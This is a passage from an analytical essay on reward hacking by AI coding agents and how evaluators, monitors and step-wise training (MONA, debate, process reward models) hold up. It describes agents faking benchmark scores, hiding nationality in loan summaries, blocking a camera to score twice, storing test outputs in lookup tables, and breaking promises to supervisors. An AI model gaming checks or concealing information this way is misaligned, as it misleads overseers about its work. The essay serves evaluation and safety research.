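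The same monitor shaped the training and measured the result, so any exploit it misses counts as a clean pass. Some of the gain could come from agents switching to shortcuts the monitor does not detect. An audit by people who did not write the monitor's rules would be a stronger test.

The team concludes more broadly that it has become easier for coding agents to produce a plausible solution than to verify one reliably. It wants an evaluator to be cheap enough for training, faithful to the user's intent and robust under optimisation, but finds that most existing evaluators have only two of these qualities. Unit tests are cheap and fairly robust but cover little of the intent. AI judges are cheap and faithful but exploitable. Expert review is faithful and robust but too slow to use at scale.

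The team concludes that no fixed reward function can remain effective as systems improve. It cites Rice's theorem, by which no single procedure can decide, for every program, whether the program has a given non-trivial behaviour. But developers don't need such a procedure, because they can require the agent to supply a proof with its program and reject the work if the proof fails. The experiments are better evidence for the team's view, though they show only that tests needed reinforcement and that reinforcing them helped. They do not compare the difficulty of checking a solution with that of producing one.

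The team's work on web pages suggests that what an evaluator observes can matter a lot. Some of the team's AI judges saw only source code and screenshots, and models learned to get higher scores from them by writing longer code. Another judge tested the page in a browser by clicking, scrolling and filling in forms. Models trained with that judge scored higher on test tasks, and their code length stayed stable.

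### Auditing the benchmarks themselves

In April 2026, a team at the University of California, Berkeley, showed that some widely used evaluators were weak. Its agent scored 100% on six benchmarks, about 98% on GAIA and 73% on OSWorld without solving any tasks, according to *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks* (Buntz, 2026).

The following month, *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), also from Berkeley, presented an automated auditor called BenchJack. It directs a coding agent to map the places where an evaluator handles material that the tested system controls, look for flaws there, and build a working exploit. The exploit may use only information and actions available to a model in an ordinary evaluation. BenchJack found 219 flaws in ten benchmarks and achieved near-perfect scores on nine. It exploited more than 90% of the tasks in OSWorld,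 compared with the earlier agent's 73%, so a low exploit rate in one audit may only mean the auditor missed flaws.

These results show what an agent can do when instructed to find exploits, not how often models use exploits unprompted. They still support premise 4, because the most damaging flaws came from the evaluator's design rather than from particular tasks. In some benchmarks, for example, the agent and the evaluator shared an environment, or the evaluator relied on output that the agent could change. A single exploit then worked on nearly every task, so subverting the evaluator was no harder on hard tasks than on easy ones.

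Wang, Li and colleagues also had a coding agent patch the benchmarks. The patches stopped almost all of the original exploits, but when BenchJack searched again, it often found others. Only four patches reduced the share of exploitable tasks by more than half. The researchers attribute the difference to the benchmarks' original designs. Benchmarks that isolated the agent from the evaluator were easier to repair, while patches rarely helped those that ran both in the same process.

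They then repeated the cycle of attack and repair on the four benchmarks that had responded best. Within three rounds, the share of exploitable tasks fell from near 100% to under 10% on all four, and to zero on OSWorld and WebArena. BenchJack could no longer find an exploit on those two, though a better auditor still might. This is still some of the best evidence against premise 5, because three rounds of automated repair closed almost every weakness that a strong automated attacker could find.

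The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards institute NIST, found cheating in its own evaluations and published guidance in late 2025. NIST's *Background* defines cheating by the evaluator's intent, whether or not the model broke an explicit rule or knew it was cheating. Evaluators can therefore decide whether a score measures ability without answering the difficult question of what the model understood.

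NIST's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* suggests adding checks that agents do not know about and preventing agents from editing files used in scoring. CAISI now runs its coding evaluations fully offline but allows some internet access in its cybersecurity evaluations. The guidance also recommends stating in the prompt only the rules that evaluators will enforce, since overly strict rules can prevent a model from using a legitimate method.

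NIST also warns that spot-checking may miss infrequent cheating. If a model cheats in 1% of runs, someone who reads 50 transcripts has about a 40% chance of seeing an example. NIST's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* describes CAISI's alternative, in which three AI models review each transcript and the system combines their scores. The reviewers also receive information about the intended solution, which made them more reliable. Developers can supply that information for a benchmark with known answers, but not for work that nobody has done before.

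### Whether the defender can keep up

An attacker needs only one route to a false score, so a defender has to close them all. If an evaluator has 100 independent weak points and its designers have a 99% chance of securing each, they have only a 37% chance of securing them all. Isolation improves these odds by leaving fewer points to defend. An evaluator that runs on a separate machine and receives only the finished work has much less contact with the agent than one that shares the agent's files. Partial hardening can also help a lot. Thaman's four changes cut the exploit rate from 6.5% to 0.8%.

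Random audits don't require anyone to anticipate each way of subverting the evaluator. An auditor who measures the real outcome, for example by running a program in many new situations, can find that the work has failed without knowing how the agent obtained its score. The number of audits doesn't have to grow with the number of possible exploits, and a small sample can be enough if the penalty for being caught is large enough. But a reliable audit can be hard to find, and auditing research advice could take years. If the verdicts are used in training, the audit also becomes part of the evaluator, and the agent may learn to exploit the auditor's mistakes.

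Defenders also benefit from checking being easier than doing. It can be hard to confirm from reading code that a suspected flaw matters, but it is easy to confirm that an agent earned full marks without doing any work. Developers can therefore have AI systems search for exploits before training begins and reliably tell when one works. Failed searches can't prove that an evaluator is secure, but the searches can improve as AI systems do.

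Regular updates can still make an evaluator worse. *Better Policies, Worse Verifier Audits* (Cieślak and Łubiński, 2026) studies tasks with two requirements, such as a mathematics answer that must be correct and in the right format. A verifier might judge the format perfectly but ignore correctness. Developers test it on the model's latest answers by measuring how often it ranks a successful answer above a failed one, counting a tie as half. If *q* is the share of failed answers that have the right format, the verifier's score is 1 − *q*/2.

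On a set of school mathematics problems, *q* was 0.16 before the model was trained, so a perfect format verifier scored 0.92. After training, the model nearly always used the right format, and most of its remaining failures were wrong answers. With *q* at 0.96, the same verifier scored 0.52, barely better than chance, even though it still judged format perfectly.

Developers might respond by retraining the verifier on recent answers, which now contain few examples of bad formatting. In experiments with electrocardiogram data, Cieślak and Łubiński found that such retraining could make a verifier worse at checking answers from other sources, which led to more violations of the requirement it was meant to enforce. Keeping known failures in the retraining data prevented the damage.

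The same could happen to a monitor that detects gaming. If it works, exploits disappear from recent runs, and a monitor retrained only on those runs could lose the ability to recognise them. The Qwen Team's monitor should be less vulnerable than one that developers replace with a version trained on the latest data, because the team adds new patterns to a list.

### Using AI systems to judge AI systems

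In the cost model of capability, developers who give harder tasks to more capable systems need to raise evaluator robustness, *E*, in proportion to *k*ᵇ. A fixed test suite can't become more robust on its own, but an evaluator that uses AI might if its AI improves along with the system it judges.

One proposal is AI-assisted critique, in which a model points out specific faults in an answer and a person checks them. Confirming that a given line of a program fails on an empty list is much easier than finding that line among thousands. *AI Safety via Debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) goes further and proposes having two AI systems argue for different answers in front of a human judge. Each debater has an incentive to expose the other's errors, so the judge may only have to settle a few narrow disagreements. If lies are generally harder to defend than to refute, more capable debaters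 should help the judge find the truth.

Early experiments gave this idea some support. Khan and colleagues (2024) had debaters argue about a text the judges could not read. Debate raised the accuracy of human judges from 60% to 88% and that of AI judges from 48% to 76%, and optimising the debaters to be more persuasive made judges more accurate. Kenton and colleagues (2024) also found that debate helped when the debaters had information the judge lacked. On other tasks, debate had mixed results compared with letting the judge answer alone. Both experiments used questions with known answers, so neither shows that debate can settle questions that experts can't yet answer.

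More recent results for AI evaluators are also mixed. *The Verification Horizon* tested them on complete programs written from a specification. For each of 104 tasks, the evaluator examined up to four programs and tried to pick the one that did best on the original tests. Qwen-Plus was right 57.9% of the time with one set of instructions and 67.4% after several revisions, including one that told it not to repair programs before judging them. Adding more detailed rules after that reduced its accuracy to 59.6%.

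In a second comparison, better models were often better judges. Qwen 3.6 Plus chose correctly 62.6% of the time and its successor, Qwen 3.7 Plus, 67.3%, but even the best evaluator, Claude Opus 4.7, reached only 70.4%. The improvement fits the hope that evaluators will get better along with the systems they judge, although the results for Qwen 3.7 Plus varied by about 10 points between runs.

The Qwen Team then used an AI evaluator to select training examples. A model trained on the selected examples scored 23.52, compared with 21.61 for a model trained on the same number of random ones. A model trained on all the examples, about twice as many, scored 24.75, so the evaluator was useful mainly when training data was limited.

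Self-review helped even less in *SWE-VERIFIER*. When MiniMax-M2.7 reviewed each of its own steps, its score went from 75.47% to 75.27%, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash's went from 72.60% to 72.67%. Self-review more than tripled the cost for both models. A model may miss a mistake in review for the same reason it made it, which would limit how much self-review improves as models become more capable.

All of these evaluators judged work that no one had optimised to fool them, so the results measure accuracy rather than robustness. A more accurate AI judge raises *E* only if it is also harder to fool. Lyu and colleagues compared two related judges and found that the more accurate one was easier to fool.

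## How do long tasks change the balance, and does judging each step restore it?

On a long task, exploiting the evaluator can become more likely to succeed than honest work even if the evaluator is no easier to fool, because honest work has more chances to go wrong. Suppose an agent gets each step right 99% of the time and a single mistake ruins the result. It completes a 10-step task about 90% of the time (0.99¹⁰), but a 200-step task only about 13% of the time (0.99²⁰⁰). An exploit that works 30% of the time at any length becomes more likely to succeed than honest work when 0.99ⁿ falls below 0.3, at *n* = ln 0.3/ln 0.99, or about 120 steps.

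If *ε* is the chance of a mistake at each step, the crossover comes at roughly ln(1/*p_g*)/*ε* steps. Making the agent ten times as reliable moves the crossover from 120 steps to about 1,200. Hardening the evaluator so that the exploit is ten times less likely to work moves it only to about 350.

Training responds more gradually than this suggests. Suppose the system tries the exploit in 1% of its attempts. The exploit then accounts for about 0.3% of rewarded attempts on 10-step tasks, 2% on 200-step tasks, 32% on 500-step tasks and 99% on 1,000-step tasks. Training starts to make the exploit more common once tasks exceed 120 steps, as the replicator equation predicts, but tasks have to be much longer before a rare exploit provides most of the reward.

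### Repairs, detection and opportunity

Few mistakes are as final as the calculation assumes. A coding agent that breaks a program often sees an error message and fixes it. The table gives the honest success rate if the agent still makes a mistake in 1% of steps but repairs some of them:

| Steps | No mistakes repaired | Half repaired | 90% repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 95% | 99% |
| 120 | 30% | 55% | 89% |
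| 200 | 13% | 37% | 82% |
| 500 | 0.7% | 8% | 61% |

But repair depends on feedback. Thaman attributed the jump in exploit rates on longer chains to agents no longer being able to check their own work.

Mistakes also cluster in particular tasks, which an average error rate hides. Suppose the agent never errs on half of its tasks and errs in 2% of steps on the other half. Its average reliability is still 99% per step, but it completes 51% of 200-step tasks, compared with 13% if the errors were spread evenly. The exploit becomes the better route after only 60 steps on the hard half and never does on the easy half.

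A longer task can also make gaming less likely to succeed. If the agent has to keep up a deception throughout the task, and a monitor has a 0.5% chance of noticing it at each step, the exploit's chance of success is 0.3 × 0.995ⁿ. The crossover moves to about 240 steps. If the monitor's chance is at least as high as the agent's own error rate of 1% per step, gaming never overtakes honest work. But this protection applies only to exploits that the monitor could notice at every step. An agent that edits a test file in its last step may face just one check, however long the task was.

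A longer task also gives the agent more chances to find an exploit. If the agent had a 0.3% chance of finding a working exploit at each step, it would find one in 3% of 10-step tasks and 45% of 200-step tasks.

### Late outcomes and early preparation

The outcome of a long task may arrive late or never. Ought's examples include forecasting the long-term effects of vaccines, setting AI policy and doing alignment research, where collecting outcomes ranges from expensive to impossible. A developer can't wait 30 years to score a 30-year forecast, so the score has to come from something available sooner, such as whether reviewers find the forecast convincing. A bad forecast may pass that review more easily than it would pass a check against the actual outcome. If the weaker proxy raises the exploit's chance of working from 30% to 60%, the crossover falls from 120 steps to about 50.

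An agent can also use early steps to prepare a later exploit. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) calls this multi-step reward hacking and defines it as an undesired strategy in which at least two steps are necessary for the high score and no single step is sufficient. For example, an agent might write the tests that will later judge its own code. Easy tests earn it nothing extra when it writes them, but they let weak code pass later. A reviewer could miss this by checking only the tests, which are correct, or only the results, which show that the code passes.

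### Longer programs in SpecBench

The 30 tasks in *SpecBench*, the benchmark by Zhao and colleagues, range from a parser for a common data format, at about 1,500 lines of code, to an operating-system kernel of about 110,000 lines. Agents write code, run the visible tests and revise over many rounds, but they can't see the tests that combine features. For a database, the visible tests check selecting, joining and grouping records separately, while a hidden test may require all three in one query. The specification already requires everything the hidden tests check, and a reference program passes both sets.

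Every model could get nearly full marks on the visible tests. The gap between pass rates on the visible and hidden tests grew with the length of the reference program. At the 90th percentile, which only a tenth of runs exceeded, the gap grew by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in length. The abstract gives 28 points, without the qualification that this describes the worst runs rather than typical ones. The largest gap was 21 points for programs under 10,000 lines and 100 points for those over 25,000. Length explains only about a fifth of the variation (*R*² = 0.21), because some short programs have features that interact in difficult ways.

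In one task, Codex had to build a C compiler. At one point it had a real compiler of 7,900 lines that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. Later in the same run, it ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler and stored the results in a 2,900-line lookup table. The table passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. The search procedure kept the table because it selected the version with the best score on the visible tests.

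Such deliberate exploits were rare. In a more typical case, an agent wrote separate code for each database feature. The program passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones, because the code for one feature did not share information with the code for others. It earned the score without achieving the intended outcome, but nothing suggests that the agent rejected a proper solution because this one was easier. Most of the growth in the gap probably comes from the tests, which check features one at a time, while the number of possible pairs grows from 45 with 10 features to 4,950 with 100.

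More capable models have smaller gaps, as the compounding calculation would predict if they make fewer mistakes per step. Even so, Claude Code's average gap was 43 to 48 points under all three search procedures the researchers tried.

More rounds of revision did not reliably close the gap either. In an earlier study, Zhao and colleagues had agents speed up kernels, which are small programs for graphics processors. The visible score was the speed of the kernel alone, and the hidden score was the speed of training a whole model with it. The gap between the success rates on the two scores grew from 26.4 percentage points after 10 rounds to 57.8 after 100. Some of this gap is probably not due to gaming. If a kernel takes up 2% of the training time, doubling its speed saves only 1% overall, which measurement noise could hide.

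Adding visible tests that combine features cut the gap on the database task from 35 points to 9, but widened it by 25 points on the C compiler. Zhao and colleagues suggest that richer tests help an agent that has the ability but lacks the signal, and can widen the gap when the combinations are hard to get right.

Human supervision during the work might help more. A C compiler that Claude Opus 4.6 wrote under continuous supervision had a gap of 14.5 points, compared with a median of 55 for unsupervised agents on the same task. But half of the 299 hidden tests came from a public test suite that had guided the compiler's development, and the compiler already passed that suite in full. It passed only about 66% of the other 149 tests, a gap of about 31 points. Most of its failures came from accepting invalid programs, which the public suite never tested for.

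### A time horizon that depends on how cheating counts

Gaming can also make it hard to tell how long a task a model can do honestly. METR (2026) met this problem when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June. METR usually reports a 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, that a model completes half the time. For this model, the estimate depended on what METR did with the runs in which it cheated:

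| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as success | Over 270 hours | Not reported |

METR does not consider any of these a robust measurement. Counting cheating as failure may understate the model's ability, because it might have solved some of those tasks honestly, while counting it as success credits the model with work it did not do. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, METR's tasks take people between a few minutes and a day, so 270 hours is far longer than any task in the test set. METR concluded from other benchmarks and the long-term trend that the model's abilities were not significantly beyond those of other leading systems.

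METR counts a run as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy the task disallows. In one case, GPT-5.6 Sol hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. This is a clear example of early preparation, because the submissions were useful for getting that information rather than for the work they contained.

The estimate that excludes cheating is so uncertain because METR had no data left for several of its most informative long tasks. Every usable attempt at those tasks must therefore have involved cheating. This fits the prediction that gaming becomes the main strategy as tasks get longer, but METR did not report cheating rates by length, and a badly guarded environment could produce the same pattern on a short task. METR also notes that its prompts and task wording may affect how often a model cheats.

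The uncertainty carries over to any forecast of when gaming becomes more likely to succeed than honest work. Suppose a model's risk of failure is the same for every hour of work. With a horizon of 11.3 hours, its honest success rate falls to 30% on tasks of about 20 hours, so an exploit that works 30% of the time would succeed more often than honest work on longer tasks. With a horizon of 71 hours, the success rate would fall to 30% at about 123 hours.

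### Ought's proposal to judge the steps

Ought proposes that developers divide a long task into short ones that each make sense independently, rather than score the final result. This approach is known as factored cognition. People could then demonstrate the short tasks and give feedback on them. The system could do some of the dividing, because a supervisor can also judge how it splits a task.

Ought illustrates process-based training with the James Webb Space Telescope. Engineers could not learn how to deploy it by launching many telescopes and keeping the designs that worked. They expected it to work because they understood its parts and their plan. Likewise, a process-based version of Ought's business adviser would learn to imitate decisions that look good in advance to a supervisor, who would have AI tools to help examine them. False accounts therefore could not improve the adviser's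 training score.

According to Ought, judging each step would let developers train systems for work whose outcome they will never observe, and would leave no outcome measure to game. In the 200-step example, each judgement concerns one step, which honest work gets right 99% of the time. An exploit with a 30% chance of getting past the supervisor at that step is therefore no longer attractive, however many steps follow. But judging steps doesn't by itself make the final result more reliable. Unless someone corrects the mistakes, the agent still fails 87% of the 200-step tasks.

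Approving each step is also not enough if training still rewards the agent for the final result, because the agent could learn to take steps that pass review but prepare an exploit. Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind designed their method to remove that incentive.

### How MONA works

The method's full name is Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. "Myopic" means that training looks only at the current step, and "non-myopic" means that the supervisor considers the future. For each step:

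1. The agent takes an action.
2. A supervisor estimates how useful the action will be for the rest of the task, without observing what it leads to.
3. Training strengthens or weakens the action according to this approval and any immediate reward.
4. Training does not pass rewards from later steps back to the action.

Ordinary reinforcement learning credits the agent's action at step *i* with the immediate reward *rᵢ* and later rewards, *rᵢ* + Σ *γʲ⁻ⁱrⱼ*, where the sum covers every later step *j* and the discount *γ* can make distant rewards count for less. MONA credits the action with *rᵢ* + *Aᵢ*, where *Aᵢ* is the supervisor's approval of that action. The agent can still learn long plans, but only through approval from a supervisor who expects the steps to help.

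Suppose the supervisor of the agent that writes its own tests checks whether the tests are correct but not whether they are thorough. Easy and thorough tests both earn 0.9. The code then earns 1.0 on the easy tests and 0.6 on the thorough ones. Without discounting, ordinary training adds the two rewards, so it credits easy tests with 1.9 and thorough tests with 1.5, and favours easy tests. MONA leaves out the later reward and credits each with 0.9, so it favours neither, even though the supervisor has not noticed anything wrong with easy tests.

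### What the MONA experiments found

Farquhar and colleagues tried this test-writing task with Gemini 1.5 Flash. Another language model checked whether the tests were valid and correct, and the agent's code then had to pass them. Under ordinary training, the agent learned to write simple tests and earned a high measured reward, but its code did badly on thorough, held-back tests. The agent trained with MONA earned less measured reward but did better on those tests. To leave room for improvement, the researchers had told the model at the start to behave like a bad programmer, so the results may not carry over to ordinary coding agents.

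In their second environment, an agent rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decided whether to lend from the rewritten version alone. The researchers built the data so that nationality predicted the rewarded decision perfectly, while cash flow agreed with it only 70% of the time. Under ordinary training, the agent learned to signal nationality through the tone of its rewrite. It described a Welsh teacher's finances favourably and an otherwise identical English teacher's more doubtfully. Changing the nationality on the application sharply reduced the agent's reward, which confirmed that its decisions depended on nationality. The MONA agent scored about as well as an agent can without using nationality, and changing the nationality made no difference.

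The loan experiment shows an agent learning to send itself a hidden message, but it gives little evidence that monitoring caused this. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality, but when the researchers accidentally reversed the penalty in one experiment and rewarded such mentions, the agent still hid the information in its tone. They think the model already tended not to mention nationality.

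The third environment, Camera Dropbox, is a small grid in which an agent should push one box into a hole. A camera ends the task when it sees a box go in. If the agent first blocks the camera with a box, it can push in two boxes and collect the reward twice. Agents trained with longer horizons learned to block the camera, but the fully myopic agent did not. When the researchers made the supervisor's approval less accurate, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task well. This narrowed the range of horizons that were long enough for the agent to do the task but too short for it to learn to block the camera.

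The theoretical paper *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) gives a related result for agents that plan using a learned model of their environment. It derives a "safe horizon" within which an agent can avoid a limited form of exploiting that model's errors. Planning less far ahead can therefore be a safeguard in its own right, although the safe distance will depend on the setting.

### Approval that depends on outcomes

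MONA's protection disappears if the supervisor's approval depends on the actual outcome. In a variation on the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues had a fixed copy of the model finish each application and used the resulting reward as approval for the summary. The agent again learned to encode nationality in the tone of the summary, this time to influence the fixed copy.

Consulting better forecasters could also reintroduce the problem. The researchers suggest that a supervisor might use a prediction market to estimate how useful a step will be. In the loan task, traders might notice the hidden nationality, correctly predict a high reward, and bid up the estimate. The supervisor would then unknowingly approve the exploit. A forecast of the score therefore can't safely replace a judgement about whether a step serves the intended outcome.

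This makes the quality of the supervisor's judgement crucial, and the only later test covered here was very small. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) replaced the ideal supervisor with simple models that learned to predict intended and gaming behaviour. The best run showed no gaming, but the agent did what the designers intended only 11.9% of the time. Heath also reanalysed the original experiment's data, without repeating the training. In those data, the agent behaved as intended 99.9% of the time under MONA with ideal approval, while ordinary training led to gaming 91.5% of the time.

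Heath's runs used at most 3,072 training steps, compared with about a million in the original. An agent that has barely learned to do anything has few chances to block a camera and score twice. Longer training might have produced a useful agent or brought the gaming back, so the pilot does not show whether learned approval is safe.

### Whether the step judges hold up

Even without a final score, the agent can still try to mislead whoever approves each step. Farquhar and colleagues prove that under MONA it keeps an incentive to influence that approval. It loses only the incentive to influence later rewards. In the test-writing task, for example, the agent could still, in a single step, write code that recognises the tests and returns the expected answers.

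Process reward models score the steps of a written solution, but they can give high scores to solutions that don't solve the problem. Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Under Attack*, trained a small language model on difficult competition mathematics using only these scores. Its solutions earned near-perfect scores, but it solved fewer than 4% of the problems. One of the reward models checked for the first wrong step, and the language model learned to write only a single sentence saying it would solve the problem step by step. That sentence made no mathematical claim, so it contained no error for the reward model to detect.

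The way training combines step scores can create another exploit. *ScalePRM* (2025) reports that models padded their solutions when the reward included the average step score. If one doubtful step scores 0.4, adding nine trivial steps that each score 1 raises the average to 0.94. Under a different formula with no penalty linked to the number of steps, models cut their solutions to a single step.

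These results are a serious objection to trusting current step judges, but they do not test MONA directly. Tiwari and colleagues combined the step scores into one reward for the whole solution, and padding raises the reward only when training credits the whole solution with the average score. If training judged each step separately and passed no reward back to earlier steps, adding trivial steps would not raise the reward for a doubtful one. An exploit that fools the judge within a single step would still work. The small model also had almost no chance of solving the problems, so exploiting even a modest weakness in the judge could dominate its training.

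Farquhar and colleagues reply that exploits confined to one step are often easier to detect and prevent. They advise developers to make each step no larger than they can evaluate accurately, and to combine MONA with other ways of improving the supervisor's judgement. This is a practical argument and doesn't guarantee detection or prevention. Judging each step also adds work. If a person needs five minutes per step, reviewing 200 steps takes almost 17 hours.

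### Tasks that do not divide neatly

Smaller steps are easier to judge only if the supervisor can see how they fit together. The database programs in *SpecBench* failed because features that worked alone did not work in combination. A supervisor who approved each feature separately could have missed the same failures that the visible tests didn't detect. MONA lets the supervisor consider the whole state of the project and the step's later consequences, which is a better safeguard than checking isolated pieces but requires more skill.

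We may not know how to divide some tasks into steps that make sense on their own. For example, a researcher may not be able to explain why a line of inquiry looks promising until it has worked. One reader, commenting on the forum version of Ought's post, worried that people have not worked out the right processes for models to follow, and that prescribing them could limit a model's creativity. Ought's answer is that the system can help divide the task. That reduces the designer's work, but someone still has to recognise a good division.

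Another reader doubted that process-based systems become easier to understand as they grow. The behaviour of a system optimised for a known goal may be easier to predict than that of thousands of lines of human-written code. On that view, people should spend their limited time on specifying the outcome better. This argument is more convincing for tasks whose outcomes developers can check, such as code with a formal specification, than for 30-year forecasts.

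### The pressure to train on results

Even a reliable supervisor may reject the best action. In 2016, the Go program AlphaGo played a move against Lee Sedol that baffled top players but later proved brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues say MONA would have difficulty producing such a move, because it rewards only moves whose value a supervisor can see beforehand. They think MONA could still exceed human performance, since people can recognise better plans than they can devise. But it gives up some good strategies that nobody understands in order to avoid harmful ones.

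Ought acknowledges the resulting competitive pressure towards outcome-based optimisation. Developers can almost always improve a system's performance on a single measure by training the whole system on it, but the system's parts then lose their separate, understandable roles. In vision and language, networks trained end to end had already replaced structured designs. Ought calls outcome-based optimisation an attractor because a system that moves towards it is unlikely to move back.

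Ought suggests that process-based systems could also be self-sustaining. If someone proposed changing a component only because it improved the overall score, another part of the system would reject the proposal for obscuring the component's role. Ought concedes that this effect is weaker, since it protects only individual systems and needs a clear line between components with an understandable role and those without one.

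One commenter on Ought's post asked why the people running the system would keep such a rule when dropping it would improve results. The commenter put more hope in cost, because developers can reuse a general vision component in many robots instead of training a new network for each one. A reply argued that operators would have a reason to keep the rule even if they ignored wider risks, because a system optimised only for results in training may behave badly in unfamiliar conditions.

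Process-based training gives up more performance when the outcome measure closely matches what designers want. In Go, the score is exactly what they want, so an agent that learns from results plays better. In the test-writing experiment, the ordinary agent earned more of the measured reward but wrote worse code. When outcomes take decades, someone has to predict them under either method, so relying on a supervisor's foresight is less of a disadvantage than it seems. But a company comparing two systems usually sees the measured reward, and may choose the system that exploits it.

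Farquhar and colleagues developed MONA for systems whose strategies people can no longer evaluate. They do not recommend it for current systems, where they would improve monitoring first. If early advanced systems cause trouble, Ought likewise expects people to switch to process-based training for the most important uses, but only if that training works well enough by then. MONA has so far worked in experiments with small models, two-step tasks and a toy grid, while developers already train coding agents on test results over more than a hundred turns.

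## Do trained systems take whatever scores highest?

The replicator equation supports Ought's argument when the system already tries an exploit and training already rewards it. It gives much less guidance about how a trained model will act when it encounters an exploit for the first time. That depends on what the model has learned from training, which researchers disagree about.

### Habits and goals

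In *Reward Is Not the Optimization Target* (2022), the AI safety researcher Alex Turner argued that training a system with reward need not make it want reward. When an attempt scores well, training strengthens the computations that led to it. If a coding agent is rewarded for repairing a date function, those computations may concern dates and code rather than scoring. Reward therefore shapes the system's habits, and the system can receive a lot of reward without having any concept of it.

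On this view, a system might also know about an exploit and never try it, because the exploit wouldn't help it get anything it has learned to pursue. Turner compared this to neuroscientists, who know that stimulating their own reward circuits would produce more reward but don't do it.

Ajeya Cotra, whose takeover scenario Turner was questioning, replied that her claim was about behaviour and that she was agnostic about whether a system would value reward for its own sake. She argued that once a system can work out which actions would score highest, taking those actions raises its score, so training pushes it to take them more often. Many motives could produce this behaviour. A system might want reward itself, or it might want something else and see high scores as a way to avoid modification.

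Another reader doubted that this pressure would be strong, because a system that has already learned reliable ways of doing what people want has little to gain from thinking about reward. Cotra disagreed. She thought that in almost every complex task, a model could score slightly higher by thinking about how people will judge it and being a little less than frank, for example by playing down a flaw in its work. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how accurate evaluators are, since a system gains less from thinking about the score instead of the task when its evaluator is more accurate.

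The two views differ on what a system will do with an exploit that training never rewarded. A system with only a habit of editing test files may ignore an answer file, even when editing no longer works. A system that has learned to work out what scores highest should use the file as soon as it sees that the answers would help. This second kind of system makes premise 3 easier to satisfy, because it doesn't have to come across each exploit by chance during training.

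Turner claimed that reward need not become a goal, so a single system that pursues reward wouldn't refute him. The experiments are more useful for showing which systems pursue reward, and after what training.

### What changes o3's behaviour

One simple test changes a model's instructions while leaving the exploit in place. METR did this in 2025 with a task from RE-Bench, its set of research-engineering problems. The agent has to make a training script run faster while producing almost the same model. The scorer compares the result with a reference copy, so an agent can copy the reference and skip the training. According to *Reproducing METR's RE-Bench reward hacking results*, METR found that o3 gamed this task almost every time, and that several changes to the prompt did little to stop it.

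In the replication, a participant in an AI safety course had o3 attempt the task ten times, and an AI judge classified all ten attempts as gaming. Telling o3 that it couldn't just copy the reference model and had to train its own made no difference, and neither did a longer, clearer prompt with the same prohibition. But when the prompt warned that any attempt at cheating would lead to disqualification, o3 gamed in only three of ten runs.

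The warning about what could happen to o3's score worked, but the prohibition, which expressed what the user wanted, did not. One would expect this from a system that weighs the score, and it matches the role of the penalty in the payoff inequality. The drop from ten to three is unlikely to be chance, but this was one model on one task, and the participant had checked the judge on only a few examples. The warning may also have worked because it described the behaviour as cheating.

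### Changing what a model believes about its grader

A prompt can also reveal that the model is taking a test. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, 2026) report that some models sided with users when told of a conflict between users and the grader (the evaluator that scores the models' outputs), because they thought this would be rewarded. The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, therefore changed what models believed by training them on invented documents.

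They define *reward-seeking* as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards. To measure it, they make two copies of a model and train each on thousands of articles, memos and other documents. In one set, the grader prefers single quotation marks in code and OpenAI's leadership prefers double ones. The other set reverses the two preferences. Both copies then write code, and no prompt mentions either preference. If *R*(G₁, L₂) is the rate of single quotation marks when the grader prefers single and the leadership double, and *R*(G₂, L₁) is the rate when the preferences are reversed, the gap is

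*R*(G₁, L₂) − *R*(G₂, L₁).

A positive gap means that the model favors the grader's preference over users'. The documents must describe both, because if they described only the grader's, a model trying to please users might adopt it on the assumption that users shared it.

Højmark and colleagues applied this to four checkpoints (copies saved at different stages) from a capabilities-focused reinforcement-learning run of o3 with no safety training. They compared four parties: the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership, and EU law as a control. For each checkpoint, they made 36 altered models, one for each combination of three style choices, six pairs of parties and two directions. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, the gap in favour of the grader grew as training went on. The gaps between the other parties changed comparatively little, so the model had not simply become more responsive to the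 documents.

The researchers then tried a choice with more at stake. An agent had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain editing tool, but it needed the tool to finish the task. The table shows how often it broke the promise:

| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
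| Late | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. The late checkpoint broke the promise about as often before reading any documents as after reading that the grader rewards finishing. Its behaviour changed much more after it read documents saying that the grader rewards honesty. By default, therefore, it already behaved as one would expect of a model that believes finishing the task is what counts.

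These results favour Cotra's prediction over a narrow version of the habit view. The preferences were invented, so a fixed habit of writing code in one style could not have tracked them. The late checkpoint seems to have learned something more general, closer to "do what the grader rewards". It remains unclear whether o3 valued reward for its own sake, because the researchers deliberately chose a definition that covers both possibilities. One could also call "do what the grader rewards" a very broad habit, which would be compatible with Turner's account.

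The evidence comes from a single training run and mostly from short programming tasks. On two of the four main coding evaluations, the increase was smaller and the evidence for it was mixed. The method also had some trouble with models trained to please a known party. It correctly identified those trained to please the grader or OpenAI's leadership, but a model trained to please users still slightly favoured the grader on three of four evaluations. Højmark and colleagues attribute this to weak training of that model. The o3 checkpoints also had no safety training, so their behaviour may differ from the released model's.

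### The same answer files, very different rates

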